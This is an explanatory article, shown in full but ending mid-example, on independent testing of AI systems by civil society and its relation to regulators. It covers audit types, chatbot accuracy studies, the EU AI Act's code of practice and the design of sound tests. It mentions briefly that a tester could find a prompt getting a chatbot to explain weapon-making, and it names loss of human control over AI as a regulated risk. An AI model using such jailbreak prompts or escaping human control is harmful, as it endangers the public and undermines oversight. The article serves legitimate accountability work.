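# Independent testing of AI systems by civil society and its relation to supervisory authorities

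## What independent testing of AI is and who does it

Fact checkers and data scientists at Full Fact, a British charity, asked leading AI chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers to 22 questions for Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* and found many of them accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

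In independent testing of AI systems, someone who neither built a system nor was hired by its maker checks how it behaves. Most testers belong to civil society, which includes consumer organisations, campaign groups, newsrooms, academic teams and similar bodies outside government and the tested industry. Some of their findings reach a supervisory authority, a public body that enforces the law on AI systems or on the organisations that use them. The authority may then open a case or run its own tests.

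### Three kinds of audit

Researchers often call such a test an audit. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) observed that the word had come to mean almost any empirical study of an algorithm. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more strictly, as an empirical study that compares a system's performance with the behaviour people expect of it, as part of a wider effort to hold someone accountable. It classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company.

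A first-party audit is a company's check on its own system. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, relies heavily on such checks. Before a company sells AI software for a sensitive use such as recruitment, it must show through a conformity assessment that the software meets the law's requirements. In most cases the company carries out this assessment itself. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* criticises this arrangement because it risks shifting regulatory power to private actors.

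In a second-party audit, the company hires someone else to do the checking. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay an outside firm to audit them every year. EU lawmakers called these "independent audits". In *The DSA's Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem*, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023), two European non-profits that test platforms themselves, doubted that the audits were independent, because even a well-meaning auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the client. This danger is usually called audit washing, the use of a weak or friendly audit to make a system look properly checked.

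A third-party audit is done by someone who has no contract with the company, as in Full Fact's case. Hartmann and colleagues include regulators in this group, along with journalists, researchers, law firms, users and affected communities. That is reasonable if the contract is the criterion, but an authority can compel a company to answer questions and impose a penalty on it, and a charity can do neither. From here on, "third-party test" and "third-party audit" therefore refer only to the work of civil society bodies, not of authorities.

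The AI Act uses "third-party" in another sense. Under the definitions in Article 3, testing and certification bodies carry out "third-party conformity assessment". A company that needs a certificate engages one of these bodies, so the assessment is a second-party audit in Hartmann and colleagues' scheme.

Third-party testers vary in size and purpose. Which?, a British consumer organisation, tested six AI tools in 2025 with questions on subjects such as health, money, law and travel, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed, and ChatGPT wrongly answered that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen states. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed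 how four AI assistants answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news content, whatever the language, country or product.

### Two older practices

Many of these tests use a method that comes from experiments on discrimination. In a typical experiment, two people who match in everything but race ask about the same flat, and the researchers compare how the landlord treats them. Social scientists call these experiments audit studies. They have run them since the 1950s, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024). The essential feature is that the researcher deliberately varies one characteristic and observes how the outcome changes.

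Accounts differ on who started this kind of testing. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier paper that credits government economists who wanted to detect racial discrimination in housing. Vecchione and colleagues trace it further back, to American civic groups that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document how common discrimination was. No civil rights statute yet protected the people concerned, so the groups had to rely on persuasion and needed facts to support it. Some discussed their results with the businesses they had tested. In the 1970s, the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits, which community groups and local researchers carried out. These audits showed discrimination against Black tenants and homebuyers across the country and influenced federal policy. On this account, outside testers and public authorities began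 working together about fifty years ago, long before any test of AI.

Researchers then began sending written applications instead of people. In a correspondence study, they send fictitious applications that are alike except for, say, a name that signals the applicant's race. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and the fictitious Black applicants got markedly fewer callbacks than the white ones. A few researchers could now do what had once taken teams of trained testers. The method allows larger and better-controlled studies, but it measures only callbacks, so it misses discrimination at the interview or in the final choice.

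Researchers later adapted this method to software. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the first papers on algorithm audits to about ten years earlier. Instead of invented applicants, testers use test accounts, whose invented profiles show what a system presents to a certain kind of user. In 2021, for example, *Wall Street Journal* reporters set up 100 automated accounts to see what TikTok's recommendation software would infer about each of them. The alternative is data donation, in which real users give the testers a copy of what a system showed or told them. AlgorithmWatch has collected such donations since 2017, including on Google, Instagram and the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Donated data does not let researchers control how users differ, as test accounts do, but it records what happened to real people.

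The other origin of independent AI testing is the comparative product test. Consumer organisations buy rival products in ordinary shops, test them in the same way and publish the results side by side, as Which? has done since 1957. The tests were always meant for shoppers, but authorities are also an audience. ANEC (2026), which represents European consumers in the writing of technical standards, cited consumer organisations' product tests as evidence when it argued for changes to the EU's rules on checking products.

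### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a kettle

Very little about testing a kettle applies to testing AI. A tester can buy a kettle, boil it several hundred times, measure the temperature of the handle and then cut it open. The results hold for every kettle of that model, wherever it is used, until the manufacturer changes the design.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently an hour later. Full Fact made consistency one of its five scoring criteria for this reason, and one of the chatbots it tested abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten. A tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If the tester asks ten times and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The result of a test is therefore a frequency, and a single screenshot of a bad answer shows that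 the error can happen but not how often.

*Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body of four UK regulators, points out that companies retrain many models on new data after release, in some cases weekly or even daily. Retraining may make earlier measurements invalid and introduce new biases. An audit therefore describes a system at one point in time, and the regulators suggested that audit certificates may need an expiry date. In chatbot tests, the correct answers can also change, since benefit rates and laws change while the test is running.

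Different people may also get different results from the same system on the same day. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) drew on usable data from 193 of 437 volunteers to show that the grocery app Instacart offered shoppers different prices for identical items at the same moment, which no single shopper could have noticed.

There is practically no limit to what a person might type into a chatbot, so testers can only try a sample of inputs, and they miss faults outside it. The value of a finding depends a great deal on how they chose the sample.

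Finally, AI testers often have to write their own standards, whereas the kettle tester can look up what counts as a safe kettle. Full Fact, for example, drew up benchmark answers to its own questions. The UK regulators said that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance. Official standards are coming slowly in the EU. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of the standards meant to support the AI Act's high-risk rules, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

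### Testing from outside and from inside

Taking the product apart is the step of product testing that is hardest to reproduce for AI. Most AI systems run on a company's own computers, and outsiders reach them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Black-box access lets testers only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal workings. Which? and Full Fact had black-box access, the same as any customer.

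How much access a third-party auditor needs depends on the question, though Hartmann and colleagues hold that black-box access is insufficient. A tester can find out whether a chatbot misstates refund rules by asking it, but will probably need the training data or the model to find out why exam-scoring software marks one group of pupils down. The UK regulators similarly say that testing outputs can reveal a problem but does not generally reveal its cause or remedy, so it is a sensible first step before a deeper technical inspection. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has itself tested outputs this way, using digital mystery shoppers to study price comparison sites.

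### Who is responsible, and to which authority

An authority can do little with a finding until it is clear which company is responsible. EU law distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in the course of its work. A software firm that sells a program for sorting CVs is a provider, and the employer that sorts CVs with it is a deployer. A company that builds a system for its own use has both roles. People who use AI privately, for example to ask a chatbot for a recipe at home, have neither role.

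The duties are heaviest for high-risk AI systems, which are those intended for uses that lawmakers regard as a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include CV sorting, credit scoring, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Classification depends on the use, so the same language model can be part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants but not when it suggests holiday destinations. Many of the chatbot answers that consumer organisations test therefore fall outside the category. The requirements for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, a tester who finds that a hiring program disadvantages women has to rely mainly on older law, which other authorities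 enforce.

| Kind of authority | What it protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Buyers, against misleading claims and unfair practices | Competition and Markets Authority (UK), Federal Trade Commission (US) |
| Data protection | People whose personal data a system uses | National Commission for Data Protection (Luxembourg) |
| Equality | People at risk of discrimination, for instance by race, sex or disability | Equality and Human Rights Commission (UK) |
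| Product safety and market surveillance | Users of products on sale; under the AI Act, fundamental rights as well | Federal Network Agency (Germany, for AI systems) |
| AI Office | The EU public, against risks from general-purpose AI models | A department of the European Commission |

The bodies in the last two rows divide supervision under the AI Act. A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks products on sale, and each EU country must appoint at least one for AI systems. The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT.

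EU governments have assigned national supervision of AI to different kinds of bodies. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists a consumer agency as the contact point in Latvia, a communications regulator in Lithuania and a cybersecurity agency in Italy. In April 2026 the list had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, some of them provisional. Germany has since chosen its Federal Network Agency, which took over on 29 July and also acts as the central complaints body, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Member states must separately identify the public authorities that enforce fundamental rights obligations in relation to high-risk AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

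The authorities' responsibilities overlap. If a CV-sorting program rejects qualified women, the equality body is concerned with the discrimination, the data protection authority with how the program uses applicants' data, and the market surveillance authority with whether the provider met the high-risk rules, once those apply. The UK has no AI Act and divides the work among existing regulators, including those for competition and consumer protection, data protection, financial services and communications. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces federal consumer protection law, and state attorneys general can bring cases under their own states' laws.

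## Reasons for testing by civil society and the objections

Companies already check many of their own AI systems, and authorities supervise them, so it isn't obvious why a charity or a newsroom should test those systems too. Most of the evidence on this question comes from outside AI. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) gathered research on audits and inspections in areas including nursing homes, restaurants, car emissions and company accounts, and asked what it implies for AI. This research is better evidence than intuition, but they describe their selection as incomplete, and a finding about restaurants may not apply to software.

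### Who pays the auditor

The argument from conflicts of interest has the most evidence behind it. Testers must use a lot of judgement in deciding which questions to ask, which groups to compare and how bad a result must be to count as a failure. An auditor who depends on the company can therefore be lenient, and has a motive to be, because a bad result can reduce the company's sales.

In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firms paid them. Other studies in their review found that car owners who can choose their inspector pick a lenient one, and that auditors of suppliers went easier on businesses they had inspected before. In Germany, several auditors examined the payments company Wirecard without exposing its fraud. Hartmann and colleagues point out that investigative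 journalists eventually exposed it.

A well-known case of audit washing in AI involves HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its software and decided the scope of the audit itself. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the data or the models. Readers of the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. HireVue later announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

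Companies can misuse outsiders' work too. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups", using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. Even if the accuracy claim was true, it did not address how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces, which was the subject of legal action in the United States and the EU.

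One objection is that campaigners have interests too. A group that opposes facial recognition gains little from a report that the technology works, and a tester who makes enough comparisons will usually find one that looks bad. If a system treats everyone alike and a tester runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

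Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers could quickly check such a claim, and that civil society organisations don't want to ruin their reputations. This is only partly convincing. Others can check a test only if the testers publish their inputs and data, and a chatbot may have changed by the time anyone tries. Nobody can check tests that found nothing and were never published. Still, campaigners and companies are usually biased in opposite directions, so an authority that hears from both is better placed than one that hears only from the company.

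### What authorities miss

No authority can inspect every AI system, so it has to choose which ones to inspect. Outside findings help with that choice if they tend to point to real problems. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results, and other work in which voluntary reports of side effects predicted safety problems with new vaccines.

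Even a public body with enough staff can overlook a whole question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested facial recognition for years without measuring whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, compared how well commercial products classified the gender of people from different groups. When the institute later tested for demographic differences, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

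False alarms are the main drawback. Every finding an authority takes up uses hours it could have spent elsewhere, and the tester doesn't bear that burden. A study of restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions, which Raji and colleagues also cite, found that the grades drew inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. A newspaper report of an embarrassing chatbot answer could easily divert an authority's time in the same way.

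Some groups also complain less than others. People in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, so an authority that only follows complaints may neglect them. This is a stronger objection to relying on complaints than to organised testing, because testers can choose to examine groups who rarely complain. An authority can also decline to pursue a weak finding, but it needs someone who can recognise one.

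The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, worries that reliance on outside audits shifts responsibility onto researchers and affected communities who may lack the resources for it. Hartmann and colleagues accept the point but argue that civil society audits should be adequately funded and run alongside official and internal ones. Their proposal depends on governments paying for both the civil society and the official audits.

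### What outsiders know

Developers mostly listen to their customers. A company that sells software to the police considers what police officers want, but residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood may want something else. Technical auditors also overlook some problems. According to research that Hartmann and colleagues quote, experts designed most of their methods to detect statistical disparities. Those methods can miss, for example, an image generator that depicts a marginalised community in a degrading way.

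Local knowledge matters even for simple factual tests. Full Fact's staff could spot a rule from the wrong UK nation because they knew the rules differ, and the European Broadcasting Union's members already worked in the languages they tested. A developer could hire people with this knowledge, but it would first have to know it needed them.

The staff of a charity that speaks for benefit claimants may misjudge what troubles the claimants most. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want affected people to take part directly, for instance through workshops and interviews.

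Another objection is that civil society groups may know about a harm without knowing how to measure it. Birhane and colleagues found that these groups were typically good at communicating their results but sometimes lacked the capacity for complex quantitative work, while academics tended to have the opposite problem. Even competent outside testers can get misleading results, for example if they send invented CVs that look nothing like real applications, or test the free version of a product when employers use a paid one.

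These objections are reasons to read outside tests carefully, but testers with limited access have still found real faults. Bloomberg reporters found bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion by having it produce 5,100 pictures of people from simple prompts. *Gender Shades* also relied on access open to ordinary customers, and after it was published, several companies' facial analysis tools became more accurate for Black women.

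### What publication achieves

The fourth argument is that published results let people outside the company judge for themselves. Buyers can choose another supplier, lawyers can bring cases, and other researchers can check the auditor's work. The evidence that publication changes behaviour is mixed. Raji and colleagues' review cites one study that found food businesses complied better with safety rules once authorities had to disclose inspection results, and others that found similar schemes ineffective.

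Birhane and colleagues made the broadest comparison for AI, reviewing 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and a selection of audits by other kinds of organisation.

| Who did the audits | What the researchers examined | Effects they found |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | ProPublica and The Markup | The greatest impact of any group, including regulatory action and changes to products |
| Campaign and research groups | Six prominent organisations, including the ACLU | Often significant, frequently through legal action |
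| Academics | 341 papers, mainly from computing conferences | Often unclear at publication, occasionally large later on |
| Public bodies | The UK data protection authority and the US standards institute | Fines from the former, influential guidance from the latter |
| Consultancies | ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI | Mostly unclear |

Some testing by civil society has had substantial effects. Journalists' work helped end the use of an algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients when allocating donated livers. The ACLU won an injunction in Idaho against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities.

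But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers picked two of the most prominent newsrooms and set them against hundreds of ordinary conference papers. Consultancies keep much of their work confidential, so they may have caused improvements that outsiders can't see. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the type of auditor matters less than the audit's goal, target, scope and communication. Audits had more effect when they named a particular company and made a specific demand, which journalists and campaigners do more often than academics.

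Companies object that publishing test results can expose trade secrets or help attackers. The first objection is weak against a test like Full Fact's, where the testers saw only what any customer can see, but it is serious when testers have internal documents or training data. The second applies even to simple tests. If a tester finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, publishing the prompt would let anyone use it.

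Other industries deal with this by publishing less, or later. The board that oversees American accounting firms does not publish defects that a firm corrects within 12 months, and the US Food and Drug Administration releases only a summary of the evidence on a new medical device. Raji and colleagues propose something similar for AI, a register of all audit reports, with at least a summary of each available to the public or to approved applicants. Companies could then not hide a bad report entirely, but readers of a summary would have to trust whoever wrote it.

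### Hired auditors with confidential access

The main alternative to civil society testing has that drawback but allows a much closer examination. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use deep access to non-public information to check the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models. The paper calls this third-party auditing, although it is a second-party audit if the company hires the auditor.

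Such an auditor could examine a model's internal workings and training, read records of management decisions, see how the company allocates its computing power and interview staff. Chatting with a public product would not provide this information. The auditor might learn that the company uses a riskier, unreleased model internally, that its security is too weak to stop someone stealing a model, or that it left unfavourable results out of its published evaluations.

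Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that deep access doesn't remove the need to trust the company. Their proposal grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and covers the whole company. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

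The auditors' full reports would also go only to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. An auditor who finds that a safeguard fails may be unable to publish the details others would need to confirm it. Full Fact, by contrast, can publish its questions, the chatbots' answers and its reasons for marking them wrong.

Another concern is that auditors may depend on money from the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry, and answer to an official "auditor of auditors". They say that ways to reduce auditors' dependence on these payments urgently need exploring, so this part of the proposal is unfinished. The trial of environmental auditors suggests that it matters a great deal. Several contributors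 to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and have a stake in how this kind of auditing develops.

Their idea of giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions, would also suit civil society. A newsroom that did this before publication would raise fewer false alarms about companies and have to publish fewer corrections.

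Frontier auditing covers only models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best, so it is not an alternative to testing by civil society for most AI systems. The algorithm that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud, which was biased against immigrants, would have fallen far short of that threshold.

### The dispute over the EU's code of practice

When the EU drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, it had to decide how much of this outside scrutiny to ask of AI companies. The voluntary code describes one way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

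The first draft asked for sufficient independent testing before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Companies fought this on several grounds:

- **The law doesn't require it.** The AI Act allows internal or external testing, so the code should make clear that external assessment is voluntary, according to *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register.
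- **It could expose secrets and cause delays.** Another submission in the register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2503310326*, warned that mandatory third-party assessments might reveal sensitive intellectual property and create bottlenecks.
- **It asks too much.** Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, criticised parts of the draft, including third-party model testing, as redundant or overly demanding, DIGIT reported.

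In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that independent assessment should be mandatory. They compared relying on internal tests to letting companies write and grade their own exams. EU law already requires outside assessment of products such as syringes and boilers. They also disputed the usual objection that a mandate would hinder innovation. Small European firms that build products on someone else's model lack the bargaining power to demand proof that it is safe, they argued, so an independent assessment would help them adopt it.

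That last point is plausible, but they offered no data for it. Their comparison with the Digital Services Act also supports less than it seems to, because platforms pay the auditors under that act. It supports using hired auditors but leaves open whether civil society should have a role.

To avoid bottlenecks, they proposed making external assessment the default and exempting a company only if it had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. As for the legal objection, a company that dislikes the code can decline to sign it and show in another way that it complies with the Act.

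The final code, published in July 2025, kept external evaluation but added a wider exemption. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before release, in addition to their own tests. One of the two exceptions applies if a company looks early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

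The other exception covers a model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and must not pose any new kind of danger that the company can reasonably foresee. The earlier model can be one that was on the market before the code appeared, so it may never have had an external evaluation. The company makes the comparison and must justify it to the AI Office.

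Evaluators must not depend on the company financially, although the definition leaves open whether a fee for the evaluation counts as dependence. They need expertise in the particular risk, good information security and, if they will see confidential information, an agreement to protect it. Few consumer organisations would qualify. Most consumer complaints also have little to do with the four risks that every signatory has to consider, which are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

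Civil society has more opportunity to test models after release. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, and they cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the companies write the selection criteria and choose the evaluators. They need to publish summaries of their own risk reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

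Neither side got all it wanted. CCIA Europe (2025), a technology industry association, called the final safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", citing external evaluations as an example. Google signed but warned about requirements that expose trade secrets, according to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025). Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

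The requirement's value will depend on what evaluators are allowed to see. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, and that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

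## Designing a test and judging whether it is sound

Testers with only a web browser can produce evidence that an authority can use, but they have to settle most of the hard questions before they send the first prompt. Official guidance helps only modestly. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards institute NIST invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, leaves out the two things a consumer organisation most needs to know: how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results.

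### The harm and the standard

Testers should first state the suspected harm precisely enough that the test could prove them wrong. "This lender's online loan checker approves fewer applicants with Turkish names than otherwise identical applicants with German names" is testable because it specifies the system, the people affected and the outcome to count. "This lender's AI is biased" is too vague, because almost any result could support it.

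Testers then need a standard to compare the system with. When a finding is meant for an authority, the best standard is usually a legal duty, because that is what the authority enforces. The consumer group Which? compared chatbots' answers about delayed flights with passengers' legal rights, and found that Meta's assistant got the timings and the amount of compensation wrong.

A company's own claim can be easier to test. If a company advertises its software as 99% accurate, testers don't have to argue about how much accuracy is enough. If the test shows the claim is false, a consumer authority may be able to act on that alone.

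Where neither exists, testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Full Fact wrote its own answers. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, took the answers for its CitizenQuery-UK benchmark from the government's website, gov.uk, so it could check more than 22,000 computer-generated questions. This is much faster than writing answers by hand, but it limits the test to topics on which the government has published clear guidance, and if a web page is outdated, the reference answer taken from it will be wrong.

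The result of a test for bias can depend on which standard of fairness the testers choose. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit by the newsroom ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found the program biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both were right about the numbers, because an imperfect program generally can't meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Testers therefore have to state which standard they used and defend it.

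### The method and the questions

The suspected harm largely determines the method.

| Method | What testers do | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched queries | Send inputs that differ in one characteristic | Discrimination in decisions or rankings | Invented people may look unrealistic |
| Test accounts | Use a service through invented profiles | Recommendations and advertising | The company may spot the accounts and treat them differently |
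| Simultaneous shoppers | Have many people request the same item at the same moment, as in the Instacart test | Personalised prices | Testers see that prices differ but not why |
| Data donation | Collect copies of what real users saw | Harm to actual users | Volunteers may not resemble other users |
| Scored questions | Mark answers against a key | Accuracy of chatbots | The result depends on the questions and the marking |

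When testers score a model's answers to set questions, they can get almost any error rate they like by making the questions easier or harder. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, separated ordinary questions from adversarial ones when it tested six AI models before the 2026 US midterm elections for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). For each of ten states, it wrote 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five adversarial ones about past controversies or disputed claims. It asked them all in English and Spanish, which made 400 prompts per model. Results on the ordinary questions estimate what a typical voter would get, and results on the adversarial ones show how easily a model goes wrong, so an average of the two would measure neither.

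A test's error rate applies only to the kinds of questions it asked, which readers often miss. NewsGuard (2025), an American company that rates news sites, announced that leading chatbots spread falsehoods 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. It had asked about false claims already in circulation, so the 35% does not measure how often a chatbot is wrong about other things, such as a recipe or a train ticket. If the claims changed between the two rounds, some of the increase may have come from harder claims.

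The wording of questions also affects the results. In a 14-day test of six chatbots, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. To see which tools would notice such an error, Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* asked about investing an annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free British savings account, and deliberately gave the wrong figure. In a separate test of money questions, Which? found that the results depended on whether the question made clear that the user was in the UK. Many users wouldn't think to mention that, so a fair test should probably include both versions.

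### Scoring, records and repetition

Testers should write down how they will score the answers before they see any of them. Someone who already knows which company's answers look bad can easily, without meaning to, draw the line between "incomplete" and "wrong" to suit the result they want. Testers can prove that they set the rules first by filing a dated plan with a public register. If they fear that the company will prepare for the questions, they can keep the plan sealed until publication.

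The scoring rule can greatly change a test's headline figure. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, reported in *Introducing NewsBench* that a chatbot's answer about the midterm elections had a 90% chance of being materially flawed. An answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards a party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the election answers in the same study contained a factual error. A reader who saw only the first figure would probably assume that chatbots get nine facts in ten wrong.

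The consultancy Dewey Square Group studied chatbots' answers to voting questions for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good and separated errors by their consequences. The researchers judged 13.9% of answers outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the broadcaster NPR. The lower figure is more useful to an authority. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An answer can be incomplete without being wrong, so the broader category may partly explain why this figure is higher than 13.9%.

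Averages across products also hide differences between them. In the Dewey Square study, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The overall rate of 13.9% describes none of them well, and an authority would need the separate figures because it can only open a case against a particular company.

At least two people should score each answer without knowing which product wrote it, and the testers should publish how often the scorers agreed. Raw agreement can overstate how consistent the scorers are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two scorers each mark 10% of answers as wrong and agree on 90% of all answers. If each had marked 10% as wrong at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the scorers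 achieved, in this case 8 of 18 percentage points, or 44%. That is mediocre and usually means the scoring rules are unclear.

For each answer, testers also need to record the exact prompt, the date and time, the product and version, the language, the location, the account and any settings. The product name alone is not enough. Which? found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and its Gemini chatbot could answer the same question differently.

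A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Testers can change it when they use a model through its programming interface, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier results. In one of his examples, removing the randomness raises a model's average score from 67% to 75%, although the model is unchanged. Testers who want to measure what ordinary users experience should leave the settings as those users have them.

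Testers then need to repeat the test. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics tool for evaluations, warns that results from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Testers can ask the same questions again, as Full Fact did, to see whether the answers change, or they can ask new ones, which broadens the test and makes it harder for a company to prepare.

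Stanford HAI took the second approach, using 150 new multiple-choice questions each day based on that day's BBC reporting. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%. Each model answered about 2,100 questions, so the measured gap between two such scores could easily be off by a percentage point in either direction. The 0.6-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3 Flash is more accurate than Grok 4.

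Testers should give the company their prompts and the answers they received, and publish its reply. Full Fact did this in an earlier trial in 2026, when it asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about claims its reporters were checking. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the programming interface instead of the consumer app, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Full Fact also asked X about Grok, but X did not respond.

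The objections about access are fair, and they limit what Full Fact could conclude about the apps. Full Fact replied that outsiders can't tell which version the apps use, so it had sampled three. Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds because it took place after Full Fact had got in touch, when many of the fact checks were probably already online for Gemini to find. Full Fact had wanted to know how the models would answer before then.

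### An invented example

Suppose a German consumer organisation wants to test the loan checker described above. It creates 500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair have the same income, debts, job and age, and only the name differs, with one typically German and the other typically Turkish. The organisation uses many names for each group, because a single name might also suggest a social class or a generation. It submits both applications in a pair at nearly the same time, in random order, in case the lender updates the system during the test.

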